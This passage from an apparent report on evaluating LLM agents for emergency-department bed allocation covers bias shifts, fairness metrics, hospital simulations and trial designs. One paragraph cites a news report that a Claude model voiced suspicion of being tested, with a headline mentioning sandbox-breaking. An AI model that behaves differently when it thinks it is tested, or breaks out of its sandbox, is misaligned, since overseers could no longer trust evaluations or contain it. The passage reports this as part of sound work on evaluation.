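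They described two patients who would each gain about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health) if treatment worked. Patient A had an 85% chance of success and patient B 82.5%, so the expected gains were

A: 0.85 × 20 = 17.0 QALYs

B: 0.825 × 20 = 16.5 QALYs

The model divided a probability between patients A and B. It then answered again after one sentence was added to the case, such as that A has no dependants and B is a primary caregiver. In the main experiment, the model could see its first answer. In a smaller comparison, each question was a separate call, so it could not. That comparison covered only cases with this narrow gap in which both patients would eventually be treated. The model was instructed to focus on clinical considerations.

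GPT-5-mini became 81 percentage points more likely to recommend patient B after being told that B was a caregiver, when its first answer was visible in the same conversation. In separate calls, the increase was 2.5 points. For a lower-income background, the increase was 64 points in conversation and 2.5 in separate calls; for a minority background, it was 45 and 5. Across four models and eight attributes, the two methods differed clearly in 16 of 32 comparisons, and the conversation produced the larger shift towards B in 11 of these. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the shift towards B was mostly smaller in conversation, where the model may have stayed closer to its first answer.

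Gibson and colleagues suggest that asking again with a new fact implies that the fact should matter. Their controls fit this explanation. Repeating the question unchanged had no clear effect, and neither did adding that one patient's case number was odd and the other's even. When they gave the favoured description to patient A instead, the shift tended to be towards A. More loaded wording, such as "marginalized", often increased the shift, but there was almost none when the patients differed by 5 QALYs.

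The effect may already be smaller in newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift in brief tests of the two strongest attributes, but those tests were too narrow to rule out the effect. A hospital can avoid much of the risk through how it designs the system. Each cycle should start from a fresh state summary, without the previous recommendation or its reasons. If stability requires a memory of the last plan, ordinary code can store it and apply the switching margin. The hospital should then test the system over a simulated night, because single-question tests would have missed most of GPT-5-mini's shift.

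### Equal treatment and unequal need

A counterfactual test checks whether the same patient would get the same answer if they belonged to a different group. Group measures compare real groups of patients, who may differ in how ill they are. The simplest, demographic parity, requires the same share of each group to receive an urgent grade.

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger patients arrive, and 40 of the older and 20 of the younger are truly urgent. Perfect triage would give urgent grades to 40% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones, so it would fail the parity test, which requires equal rates. The hospital could pass with the same 60 urgent grades only by giving 30 to each group. At least ten urgent older patients would then miss out on an urgent grade, and at least ten non-urgent younger patients would receive one.

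Another measure requires equal error rates. Suppose triage finds 90% of the urgent patients in each group and wrongly upgrades 10% of the rest:

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients graded urgent | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
| Other patients graded urgent | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of urgent grades that are right | 86% | 69% |

The error rates match, but an urgent grade now means something different in each group. A third measure, calibration, requires it to mean the same in every group. As Young and Matthews note, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a system generally can't have both equal error rates and calibration when the groups differ in how often their patients are truly urgent, so someone has to choose between them.

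A system can also pass a group test but still fail individual patients. DeepSeek had the largest gap against women in the paired test, but among real patients it placed at the same level, the admission rates of men and women differed by at most 1.3 points. Even a useless system can achieve parity. When Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step, it put 93% of cases at level 1, and the shares of men and women with an urgent grade differed by only 0.2 points.

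For bed allocation, the most informative group measure is probably the share of urgent patients in each group whom the system graded too low or left waiting too long. Unlike parity, this measure accounts for patients' need. Evaluations should also include a counterfactual test for attributes that should have no influence, such as insurance. Assessing the influence of age requires clinical judgement, because the same heart rate can mean different things at 30 and at 80.

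### Fairness through negotiation

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* that fairness can emerge when agents negotiate, even if neither agent is fair alone. The title refers to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They accept that debate does not remove this limit, but argue that it can produce workable compromises.

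The test used invented groups of eight patients who needed intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery. One agent read extracts from a philosopher, such as John Stuart Mill on utility or John Rawls on protecting the worst-off. Its opponent had either no ethical guidance or instructions to favour patients who were white, young, male and rich. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 and exchanged proposals for three rounds. Combining 50 patient groups, six ethical theories and two kinds of opponent gave 600 debates.

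The best evidence for the argument is that biased agents sometimes made concessions. In one debate, the biased agent first gave four patients nothing, then later offered some of them small amounts of medicine and nursing but no surgery. The average results are less encouraging. When the agent guided by Rawls faced the biased agent, its final plan met 59.3% of the worst-served patient's needs on average, while the biased agent's plan met 6.1%. The Rawls agent's plan had met 66.8% against the unguided agent, so the biased opponent may have moved it away from its principle.

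These are scores for two separate final plans. The results do not include average scores for the agents' opening plans or for a single agreed plan, so they don't show whether negotiation made allocations fairer. The scoring is also generous, because any amount above zero counts as meeting a need. A patient who needs ten hours of nursing and gets one scores the same as a patient who gets all ten.

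Two of the six measures also conflict with counterfactual testing because they give extra credit for treating patients from disadvantaged groups. A plan that scores well on them may change when only a patient's income changes, which a counterfactual test would count as bias. A hospital may have good reasons to favour disadvantaged patients, but its leaders should decide openly whether to do so, as with the weight on waiting time.

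In the debate that Chaki and colleagues present in full, the agents' final plans used 50 and 53 units of a medicine when only 45 were available. The guided agent's opening plan stayed within the limit and met half the needs of the worst-served patient. After three rounds, that share fell to a quarter.

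## Testing agents on simulated hospitals

The agents in that debate handed out eight more units of a medicine than the hospital had, but the patients were invented, so nobody went without treatment. A simulated ED can test a whole night of decisions, also without risk to real patients. Unlike single cases, it can show how one decision affects later ones. If an agent gives away the last side room at 2 a.m., the room is still full when an infectious patient arrives at 3 a.m. The results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real department, so a hospital needs to know how its builders made it and what they compared it with.

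### Building a simulated department

Most simulations of an ED need the same six parts:

| Part | Usual source | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Average number of patients in each hour | Queues form at the wrong time of day |
| Acuity mix | Share of past visits at each level | Too many or too few patients jump the queue |
| Service times | Recorded length of triage, treatment and tests | Beds become free too early or too late |
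| Routing | Share of patients who go for a scan, home or to a ward | Delays build up in the wrong place |
| Beds | Open spaces in each area | Waits are too short or too long |
| Staff | Rosters | Night shifts look better or worse than they are |

Service times are easy to get wrong. Suppose the records show 90 minutes between a scan order and the scan, but the patient spent 70 of those minutes in a queue. A simulation that treats all 90 minutes as scanning time and then adds its own queue counts the wait twice. Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026), in *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models*, tried to avoid this by removing the waiting time from records of a Boston ED. The records don't separate waiting from treatment, so they had to assume that unusually long gaps included a wait.

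In a discrete-event simulation, patients move through queues and services while the clock jumps from one event to the next. Suppose a patient arrives at 10 p.m. The program draws an acuity level at random from the hospital's usual mix, draws a triage time of six minutes, and writes "triage ends, 10.06" in a calendar of future events. It then jumps to the earliest entry, perhaps another patient leaving a bed at 10.03. It gives that bed to the next person in the queue and adds the end time of that person's treatment to the calendar.

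Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of this kind for *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, using records of 308,196 visits to a large hospital in the south-eastern United States. The average stay was 330.0 minutes in the simulation and 329.3 minutes in the records. Matching an average is a modest test, because a simulation in which every patient stayed 330 minutes would pass it. The researchers also compared the spread of stays, but only by eye.

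An agent-based simulation represents patients and staff as separate entities that follow behavioural rules. In Delos Reyes and colleagues' version, each patient has an age, vital signs, an acuity level and a list of treatments. At every time step, new patients arrive, free beds go to the most urgent patients, and those already in beds move on to their next treatment. The length of a stay depends on how long the patient waits for beds and staff, and is not set in advance. The median stay was 5.81 hours in the simulation and 5.85 in the records. The match was less close for patients at acuity level 2, whose median stay was 6.32 hours in the simulation and 6.70 in the records.

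The choice between the two methods depends on whose behaviour matters. Discrete-event models often leave out how individual staff behave, according to *From Coordination to Personalization* (2025). Baigorri, Cildoz and Mallor (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Physicians' Behavior Variability on Performance Indicators*, add that traditional models tend to treat all physicians as if they worked the same way. Their own model combines the two methods so that physicians can differ. Another reason to add agents is that patients' own decisions can change how many people need a service, according to *Managing Shared Hospital Capacity for Medical Tourism* (2026).

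None of these simulations needs a language model. In an LLM-driven simulation, a model replaces some of the written rules, such as the rule for whether a patient who has waited four hours for a doctor goes home.

### When a simulation is a digital twin

*An Agent-Based Architecture of the Digital Twin for an Emergency Department* (Moyaux, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions based on how data moves between the hospital and the simulation. In a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. A digital shadow receives the hospital's data automatically, but people have to carry any result back. In a digital twin, data flows automatically in both directions. Researchers and vendors often use "digital twin" more loosely, for any detailed hospital simulation.

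The last definition would let the simulation act on the department without human approval, much like autonomous mode. Moyaux and colleagues reject this for an ED and put a person between the simulation's suggestions and the hospital. They argue that every model simplifies reality, so when the simulation and the hospital differ, the simulation has to change. They also expect doctors to disagree with some suggestions, and want the software to detect this and update its advice.

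Their design has three settings. The first shows the department as it is now. The second keeps synchronising with the department and also simulates one possible future. The third copies the current state, disconnects, and simulates as many futures as the user wants. An allocation system could use the third setting before recommending the side room for the woman with fever. It could simulate the rest of the night 200 times with her in the room and 200 times with the room kept free, and count how often a sicker infectious patient arrives before morning.

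In their demonstration, Moyaux and colleagues used a second simulation in place of the real ED, so they did not have to deal with late entries, missing records or beds mistakenly marked clean.

*Proactive Forecasting with a Digital Twin in Emergency Departments* (Planas, Bruballa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent simulation from Sabadell, near Barcelona. It compares its predictions with conditions in the ED every hour and adjusts its settings when the gap grows too large. The team leaves the connection to real-time data for future work, so the simulation is not yet a digital twin by the strict definition.

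A live connection keeps the starting point accurate, but the simulation can still be wrong about what happens next. It may start with the right number of patients in the waiting room at 2 a.m. but use a wrong estimate of how fast the night doctor works. Ahmad, Chickarmane and colleagues (2023), who were building a digital twin to study bed turnaround, name validation as a key challenge in *Validation of a Hospital Digital Twin with Machine Learning*.

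### Agents as staff and agents as managers

LLMs can play the people in a simulated hospital, as they do in EDSim, or manage the hospital by deciding which patient gets which bed. A model that plays staff should behave like real staff, with their delays and mistakes, while a model that manages beds should get good results for patients, whether or not it behaves like a human bed manager.

In *A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation*, published in Nature Medicine, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test LLMs as hospital managers. NDTV reports that the researchers compare existing tests of medical AI to written examinations. Their simulator's "hospital engine" would track beds, staff workloads and equipment, while its "patient engine" would make patients better or worse as time passes and treatment continues. If the LLM ordered many tests for one patient, it might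 use up capacity that another patient needed, and a delayed test could allow an illness to progress. The simulator would score both the patients' outcomes and the running of the hospital. This design would suit bed allocation, but the paper proposes a framework and does not establish how well any LLM would run a hospital.

*Multi-Agent Systems in Emergency Departments* (May 2026) presents a hybrid simulation of an ED, checked against published performance indicators and the known effects of interventions. It adds a proof-of-concept multi-agent system that explores different resource allocations by reading an event ledger, a running record of what has happened in the department. The comparison with known interventions is a better check than most simulations get because it tests how the simulated department responds to a change, but it validates only the simulator, not the agents.

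### EDSim and the records it came from

EDSim, the University of Calgary simulator, uses LLMs to play staff and patients. Wu and colleagues based it on a major Canadian trauma centre and its floor plan, with up to 75 treatment beds, four trauma beds, 15 physicians and 25 bedside nurses. At each time step, the program uses the hospital's average hourly arrivals to set the chance that a new patient appears, and draws the patient's complaint from the hospital's past mix of complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, writes the conversations. The agents walk through the building square by square, and patients occupy beds, go for scans and sometimes leave before seeing a doctor.

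Wu and colleagues found that agents behaved inconsistently when the LLM alone controlled them, so they wrote much of the behaviour into the code. Fixed rules move patients from one stage to the next and rank the queue for beds by acuity level and then by waiting time. The triage nurse agent talks to patients, but each patient's acuity level comes from a standard table because the researchers considered LLM-generated levels unreliable. Patient agents cannot start conversations because their open-ended talk often drifted off topic. The LLM still decides whether a patient walks out, and the length of its conversations affects how long triage and consultations take.

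The preprint reports that waiting times in a normal period closely match the hospital's records. The medians, in minutes, are:

| Acuity level | Simulated patients | Arrival to physician: records | Arrival to physician: EDSim | Physician to decision: records | Physician to decision: EDSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 127.5 | 243 | 195.0 |
| 2 | 79 | 111 | 175.1 | 248 | 206.8 |
| 3 | 84 | 203 | 197.4 | 185 | 161.2 |
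| 4 | 11 | 212 | 236.7 | 97 | 326.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 195 | 195.2 | 69 | 204.0 |

EDSim matches the real hospital well for level 3 patients but poorly for the most urgent ones. Level 1 patients, who may be in cardiac arrest, wait a median of more than two hours for a physician in EDSim, compared with eight minutes in the real hospital. There were only ten such patients, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Level 2 patients wait 58% longer in EDSim than in the real hospital. After the physician arrives, level 4 patients take more than three times as long in EDSim as in the real hospital, although this figure is based on 11 people.

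Wu and colleagues acknowledge the delay at level 1 and attribute it to the time that LLM calls and walking across the map add to every interaction, which sets a minimum on how fast anyone can be seen. That minimum can't explain the whole delay, because the quickest tenth of level 1 patients reached a physician within about 18 minutes. A likelier cause, which they mention as another limitation, is that simulated staff do not stop other tasks to gather around a dying patient, as a resuscitation team would.

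This error would undermine a test of an allocation system. A level 3 patient waits about 25 times as long as a level 1 patient in the records, but only about 1.5 times as long in EDSim. An allocation system could make a serious mistake about who goes first in EDSim and hardly change the results, because urgent patients there already get little priority.

EDSim also does not model inpatient beds, though it can keep an admitted patient in an ED bed for a random time within a range that the user sets. In the records, level 2 patients stayed an average of 201 minutes after the decision about where they should go next, compared with 62 minutes in the simulation. A hospital could use EDSim to ask what would happen if it closed a treatment area, but not to compare two ways of assigning ward beds, since neither would change how long simulated patients wait in the ED after admission.

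Even the better figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wu and colleagues took the arrival rates, acuity mix, service times and transfer delays from the same hospital whose records they later used to check the results. They also list average waiting times among the calibration data, and a simulator tuned to a hospital's waits should come close to them. A stronger check would be to tune the simulator on one year's data and predict the next year's waits, or to tune it at one hospital and predict waits at another after changing only the staffing, layout and arrivals.

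In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues raised arrivals by 60%, kept staffing the same and slowed bed turnover. The average time from arrival to physician rose from 223 to 390 minutes, and the average total stay rose from 552 to 968 minutes. Longer waits are expected in these conditions, but the researchers had no records from a comparable surge to check the size of the increase against. They also changed arrivals and bed turnover together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In their code repository, they list the paper as under review at npj Digital Medicine.

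### Why a good fit at baseline is not enough

Suppose a hospital's records show that patients wait 60 minutes on average to see a doctor. One simulation matches that average with a 50-minute wait for a bed and then 10 minutes for the doctor, while another matches it with 10 minutes for a bed and then 50 for the doctor. If an allocation system halves the wait for a bed and changes nothing else, the first simulation predicts a total wait of 35 minutes and the second predicts 55. A hospital that had checked only the total wait against its records could not choose between them.

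Checking each stage separately would settle this case, just as it exposed the problem with level 4 patients in EDSim. A more demanding check uses a change the hospital has already made. If it opened a 12-bed ward two years ago, the builders could tune the simulation on data from before the opening, simulate the new ward, and compare the predicted waits with the actual ones. This tests the simulation only on that kind of change, so one that correctly predicts the effect of more beds may still be wrong about the effect of a new rule for assigning them.

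#### Searching for the best policy

Errors in a simulation become more harmful when software searches it for the best policy. Imagine 100 policies that would all produce an average wait of 60 minutes in a real hospital. The simulation estimates each one with a random error, typically about 5 minutes either way (a standard deviation of 5 minutes). The luckiest of the 100 will appear to have a wait of about

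60 − 2.5 × 5 = 47.5 minutes

so the search reports an improvement of 12.5 minutes that doesn't exist. Running the winning policy again with new random arrivals removes most of this illusion. It doesn't help if the simulation is wrong in the same direction every time, since the search will then settle on whichever policies benefit most from the mistake.

The staffing plan from Sabadell shows what a search can produce. Planas and colleagues simulated 30 extra patients arriving at noon on a Monday. The average stay began to rise noticeably after two to three hours, which they present as the time available to act. Their software then looked for a combination of staff that would bring the average stay back to its target:

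| Staff on duty | Initial plan | Selected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 5 | 14 |
| Junior doctors | 7 | 5 |
| Senior nurses | 10 | 7 |
| Junior nurses | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 34 |

The plan works in the simulation, and the researchers describe its resource limits as realistic, but few hospitals could find nine more senior doctors by mid-afternoon on a Monday. Like a rule checker, the search applies only the limits that someone has written down.

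A small assumption about staff can also produce a very large simulated benefit. In the Kyoto simulation described earlier, Zhang and colleagues let each department's network call in extra staff to speed up discharges by up to 15%. They describe this ceiling as realistic but do not measure it in a hospital. According to the queueing formula for a 20-bed ward with 95% occupancy and an average stay of five days, a patient waits 91 hours on average for a bed. The wait falls to about 10 hours if the ward discharges patients 15% faster, but only to 34 hours if it discharges them 5% faster. Anyone testing such a system should therefore repeat the test with smaller gains, including none.

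#### People who change their behaviour

Past records can't show how staff will respond to a new system. Under the scoring formula from the 2 a.m. example, moving the woman with the infected leg from level 3 to level 2 would raise her score from 8 to 16. Nurses who worked with the system would soon notice, and some would choose the more urgent level for a borderline patient who badly needed a bed. If enough nurses did this, level 2 would become a poor measure of urgency. A simulation that draws acuity levels from last year's mix would miss this change, so it wouldn't show the system getting worse over time.

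Patients also adapt when waits get shorter. Fewer people leave before being seen, and some who would have stayed at home may come in. Both effects add patients to treat, which offsets part of the improvement.

The best argument for LLM-played staff is that they might react to a new policy in ways nobody had programmed. A simulated charge nurse might refuse a recommendation because her unit was already struggling. This is difficult to achieve, since EDSim's builders had to restrict the LLM to make staff behave consistently, which also removed much of its freedom to react. Even with more freedom, an LLM nurse might be more obedient than a real one, or argue in ways that no nurse would. Before treating an LLM nurse's reactions as a forecast, researchers would have to compare them with those of real nurses who face the same recommendations.

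#### Rare events and recognised tests

A simulated night contains few of the events that cause the worst harm. If an agent handled all ten of EDSim's level 1 patients safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such patients without a failure.

A computer can easily generate 300 level 1 patients, but it needs data to base them on. Delos Reyes and colleagues ran their simulation 1,000 times using patients from one set of records, and drew each patient about nine times on average in their surge tests. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't add kinds of patients, equipment failures or mistakes that are missing from the records. A simulation built from quiet years may therefore be little help in predicting what happens on a night when the bed board fails during a multiple-vehicle crash.

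The agent may also behave differently in a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic found this model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which the company says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A silent-mode trial on live data would give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a simulated bed board with invented patient names and tidy notes, which gives plenty.

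### Rejecting bad policies and rehearsing surges

Failure in a simulation is often more informative than success, because a simulated hospital is usually easier to run than a real one, with accurate records and staff who do as they are told. If a policy makes patients wait longer even there, a hospital has good reason not to try it on real patients. Gupta and colleagues' queue system, for example, raised the average wait from 33 to 77 minutes in a simulated clinic.

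The simulation still has to be accurate about whatever the policy changes. A good system for fast-tracking level 1 patients might fail in EDSim because the simulated staff can't respond quickly enough for it to help.

#### A full-capacity protocol

Aram and colleagues used their simulation to test a full-capacity protocol, a set of emergency measures for a crowded ED, before trying it in a hospital. In their version, the hospital opens ten hallway beds, brings in five temporary nurses and stops accepting transfers from other hospitals. Preparing these measures takes three hours, so the researchers asked whether it would help to start before the department gets crowded.

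They defined crowding with a threshold based on the number of people in the waiting room over the previous 48 hours:

threshold = μ + zσ

where μ is the average of the hourly counts, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary), and z is 1, 2 or 3. Under the usual approach, the protocol starts when the count reaches the threshold. Under the early approach, it starts when a forecast for six hours ahead exceeds the threshold two hours in a row, or when the waiting room has been filling for four hours and more than 80% of treatment rooms are in use. The forecasts come from a conventional machine-learning model, not an LLM, and miss the true count by about 2.5 patients on average.

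Each approach ran ten times, for one simulated year each time. With z set to 2, the early approach reduced the time spent above the threshold by about 5%. It started the protocol about ten more times over the year, but each use was about 125 minutes shorter. Average stays were about four minutes shorter and average waits about one minute shorter, but neither difference was statistically significant. With z set to 1, which makes the protocol start more readily, the time above the threshold fell by about 21%.

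These modest results are useful partly because they show, before any live trial, that starting this protocol earlier probably won't shorten the average wait. When the researchers varied the settings, a slower start reduced the benefit, although extra beds and nurses could partly make up for it. A hospital should therefore measure how long its staff need to open ten hallway beds before it runs a live trial.

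The reduction in crowding is less certain. The researchers trained and tested the forecasting model on the same simulation, where arrivals follow patterns it has already learned. They also assume that staff carry out every measure fully as soon as it takes effect. In addition, the moving threshold can hide prolonged crowding. If the waiting room usually holds 20 people with a standard deviation of 5, the threshold with z at 2 is 30. If the count then stays at about 40 for two days with a standard deviation of 3, the threshold rises to 46, and a waiting room twice as full as usual no longer counts as crowded. Reporting the number of hours with more than 30 people waiting would avoid this.

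#### A mass-casualty surge

A hospital can't arrange a disaster to see how its software copes. Delos Reyes and colleagues simulated four-day emergencies at the Boston ED instead, and tested three conventional machine-learning models that predict at triage whether a patient will stay longer than four hours. In separate runs, they increased arrivals, removed clinicians or slowed down laboratory tests. The table shows the mildest and most severe version of each change, with results for one of the three models, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees):

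| Conditions | Median stay (hours) | Patients staying over four hours | Long stays missed per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.81 | 75% | 6.6 |
| 5% more arrivals | 6.20 | 78% | 7.8 |
| 20% more arrivals | 9.07 | 87% | 11.2 |
| 5% fewer clinicians | 6.02 | 76% | 7.1 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 8.72 | 88% | 10.6 |
| Laboratory tests 5 minutes slower | 6.33 | 79% | 7.6 |
| Laboratory tests 20 minutes slower | 8.39 | 89% | 10.7 |

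Across all three models, the number of long stays missed rose from 4–7 per 100 patients to 5–11. Recall, the share of long stays that a model identifies, fell by 0.01 to 0.04. When arrivals rise by 20%, this drop accounts for about three-quarters of the extra misses. The rest occur because more patients stay a long time.

The cause is that the models use each patient's age, vital signs, medical history, complaint and acuity level, but not how busy the department is. A man with a sprained wrist gets the same prediction on a quiet day as during a disaster, although he will wait much longer during the disaster. An allocation system that relied on these predictions would therefore underestimate how long beds would stay occupied during a disaster, when accurate estimates are most needed. Adding the number of waiting patients as an input might fix much of this, and the hospital could test the new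 version in the same simulation before the next emergency.

The surge is milder than its name suggests. The extra patients are copies of ordinary ones, so the simulation has no influx of burns or crush injuries, and a 20% rise spread over four days is far less sudden than 50 casualties in an hour. Delos Reyes and colleagues had no records from a real disaster to compare with their results. The experiment is good evidence that predictions get worse under load, but the exact numbers would not apply to an earthquake.

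#### A fair test for allocation agents

A hospital could test LLM agents in the same way. It should start with a simulation that includes wards, cleaning and staffing, and run the agents, a solver and the two-line priority rule on the same nights, with the same patients arriving at the same times, so that none of them looks better just because it had quieter nights. The hospital should report the longest waits for urgent patients as well as the average wait, because the average can fall while the sickest patients wait longer.

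The test should then introduce problems during the simulated nights, such as the simultaneous emergencies and system failures that Luo and colleagues suggest. For bed allocation, it could mark a dirty side room as clean, withhold tonight's roster, or have a ward refuse a patient it had agreed to take. It could also make the simulated staff ignore one recommendation in three, to see whether the agents adjust their plans or keep assigning beds that other patients already occupy.

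## Testing against live operations

A hospital that is satisfied with its simulated results still has to test the agents on its own records, then its live data and finally its patients. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, published in September 2026, recommends a similar path for laboratories. After validation comes a period in silent mode, then a pilot in which a person approves every action, the system has limited privileges and staff have a tested fallback. For bed allocation, the sequence would have four steps:

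| Test | Who sees the output | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past shifts | Researchers | Broken rules, misread notes, disagreements with staff | What would have happened under a different allocation |
| Silent mode | Researchers | The same faults on live data, with late entries and outages | Any effect on patients or staff |
| Advisory mode in one unit | Staff in that unit | Whether staff use the advice and whether the suggested beds are usable | Whether the whole hospital does better |
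| Controlled comparison | Staff in randomly chosen periods or hospitals | Effects on waits, workload and common harms | The rate of very rare harms |

### Replaying past shifts

In a replay, researchers give the agents the records of a past night in the order that staff entered them, then compare the agents' choices with what staff did. Replays are inexpensive and can cover years of data. Code can count the plans that break a hard constraint, and nurses can check a sample of triage notes for facts the LLM missed. At each step, the records must show only what staff knew at the time. If a patient arrived at 2 a.m. and a nurse ticked the isolation box at 4 a.m., a replay that loads the finished record on arrival gives the agents that fact two hours too early.

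Replay suits predictions because the record shows what actually happened. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, replayed six years of visits to a hospital in Western Australia and checked a model's predicted admissions against the actual ones. Replay is less suited to allocations, because the record doesn't show what would have happened under a different choice. Suppose the bed manager gave the side room to the woman with dementia, and the agents would have given it to the woman with fever. The record may show that the woman with fever stayed in the ED until 11 a.m., but not how long the woman with dementia would have waited instead, or who would have avoided catching influenza. The problem grows through the night, because every later entry on the bed board was made after the bed manager's choice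 was carried out, not the agents'.

*AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of a new policy from decisions that people made under an old one. The simplest form uses past cases in which staff did what the agents would have done, and gives extra weight to choices that staff rarely made. This can work for single decisions, but few whole shifts will match, and those that do are probably the easy ones. If the agents and the staff agree on 80% of decisions, and each agreement is independent of the others, they agree on ten in a row 11% of the time and on every decision in a shift of thirty about once in 800 shifts. Staff may also have chosen differently on other shifts for reasons that nobody recorded, and weighting cannot correct for that.

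### Silent mode, then one unit

In silent mode, the agents work from live records instead of old ones, so they have to cope with failed queries and rooms marked clean by mistake. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicts length of stay in silent mode for six months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions, kept them hidden from clinicians, and then compared them with the actual stays. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a silent run can also show how well a model works for different groups of patients and how many alerts it would send.

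Silent mode, like replay, cannot show how an allocation system would handle the consequences of its own decisions. The agents read the real state of the department at every cycle, but that state results from the staff's decisions. If the agents would have filled every side room by midnight, the test does not show how they would manage at 3 a.m. with none free. The hospital can still learn how often a recommended bed turns out to be unusable, how often the recommendation changes within 15 minutes, and how often the system fails to answer. It can also show experienced bed managers the staff's plan and the agents' plan for the same moment, unlabelled, and ask which they would choose.

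The hospital would have to set its own criteria for passing a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, cites earlier work that found no formal guidance for such trials and no agreed terms for describing them.

Advisory mode in one unit is the first test that can change a patient's care. It shows whether staff look at the recommendations, how much time they spend on them, and which ones they reject. A high rate of agreement is hard to interpret, because it may mean the advice is good or staff have stopped checking it. The unit's waiting times are also hard to interpret. If a respiratory unit fills its beds sooner by taking patients who would have gone to the medical ward, its waiting times improve while the hospital's stay the same.

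### Patients who share beds

Randomly assigning individual patients to the agents or the bed manager can produce misleading results, because patients waiting for the same beds affect each other. Drug trials can randomize this way because one patient's tablet usually has no effect on the next patient. Suppose ten patients wait an average of six hours, and researchers randomly assign five to the agents and five to the bed manager. If the agents simply move their own patients up the queue, those five might wait four hours on average and the other five eight. The trial would show a four-hour reduction, but if the agents managed all ten patients, the average wait would still be six hours.

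The trial can also underestimate the benefit. If the agents get rooms cleaned sooner, patients in both groups might wait five hours instead of six. The trial would then find no difference between the groups, even though the system had saved each patient an hour.

Statisticians call this interference. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) gives the ED as an example, since a sudden rise in demand lengthens the waits of patients who arrive later. *Operational Dosage* (2024) describes a similar problem in any service with limited capacity, and adds that interference affects a trial's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real effect.

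*The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* compared two triage methods by randomising groups of patients. It did not randomise individuals because constantly switching between methods could slow the department down and put patients at risk, and because busy nurses might fall back on one method for everyone.

### Switching whole shifts on and off

A switchback experiment avoids the problem of a shared queue by having the whole department use the same system at any one time. A random schedule, drawn up in advance, sets which shifts, days or weeks use the agents and which use normal practice.

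Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Implementing wait-time reductions under Ontario government benchmarks (Pay-for-Results)*, tested a change in staffing rather than software. They randomised 131 weekday shifts at a Toronto ED, and on 65 of them an extra doctor and nurse started assessing patients who had no bed yet. The median time to see a physician fell from 81 minutes to 55. Among more urgent patients who went home without seeing a specialist, the median stay fell by 24 minutes. For admitted patients, the change in length of stay was not statistically significant, which would be expected if most of their delay comes from waiting for a ward bed.

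The trial covered about 6,300 visits, but these were not 6,300 independent pieces of evidence, because patients on the same shift share the same staff and the same crowding. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients per shift and r measures how similar their outcomes are. With 48 patients a shift and the value of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used for r, the divisor is 5.7, so the trial had about as much information as 1,100 independent patients would give. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the same warning about switchbacks in general. With six blocks of time, three on and three off, there are only 20 possible schedules. Even if the three best blocks were all ones with the agents switched on, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

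#### Carry-over between periods

Short blocks give more random assignments, but they also allow one period to affect the next. Suppose the agents keep a side room free overnight for infectious patients. If normal practice resumes at 8 a.m., the day staff start with an empty side room, which improves their figures. When the agents take over again, they may start with full side rooms. The comparison then makes the agents look worse than they are.

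Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, describe the same effect in ride-hailing, where a dispatch system that positions drivers well leaves them in good positions for a worse system that runs next. In their model, carry-over fades steadily but never fully disappears. Halving the error of a standard switchback experiment takes at least eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed without carry-over. Discarding data from a suitable period after each switch reduces this to close to four times.

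How much to discard depends on what the agents control. If they only choose treatment spaces within the ED, most patients affected by one day's choices have left by the next morning, and single days might work. Ward beds take much longer to clear. With an average stay of five days and random departures, the share of patients still on the ward t days after a switch is

e^(−t/5)

which is 82% after one day, 37% after five and 5% after fifteen. A hospital that used four-week blocks and discarded the first fifteen days of each would keep 13 days per block, and a whole year would give it only 13 random assignments.

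Cheng and colleagues tried to limit carry-over by leaving two control days between shifts with the extra team, but the team worked 65 of 131 weekday shifts, so those shifts can't all have been that far apart. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of trial runs to find out how long carry-over lasts. No gap will remove what staff have learned. If nurses notice that the agents always fill side rooms last, they may start doing it themselves, making the two arms of the trial more alike each month. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems among the conditions in which switchbacks may be unsuitable, and a hospital that changes how it assigns ward beds could have all three.

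### Staggered rollout across hospitals

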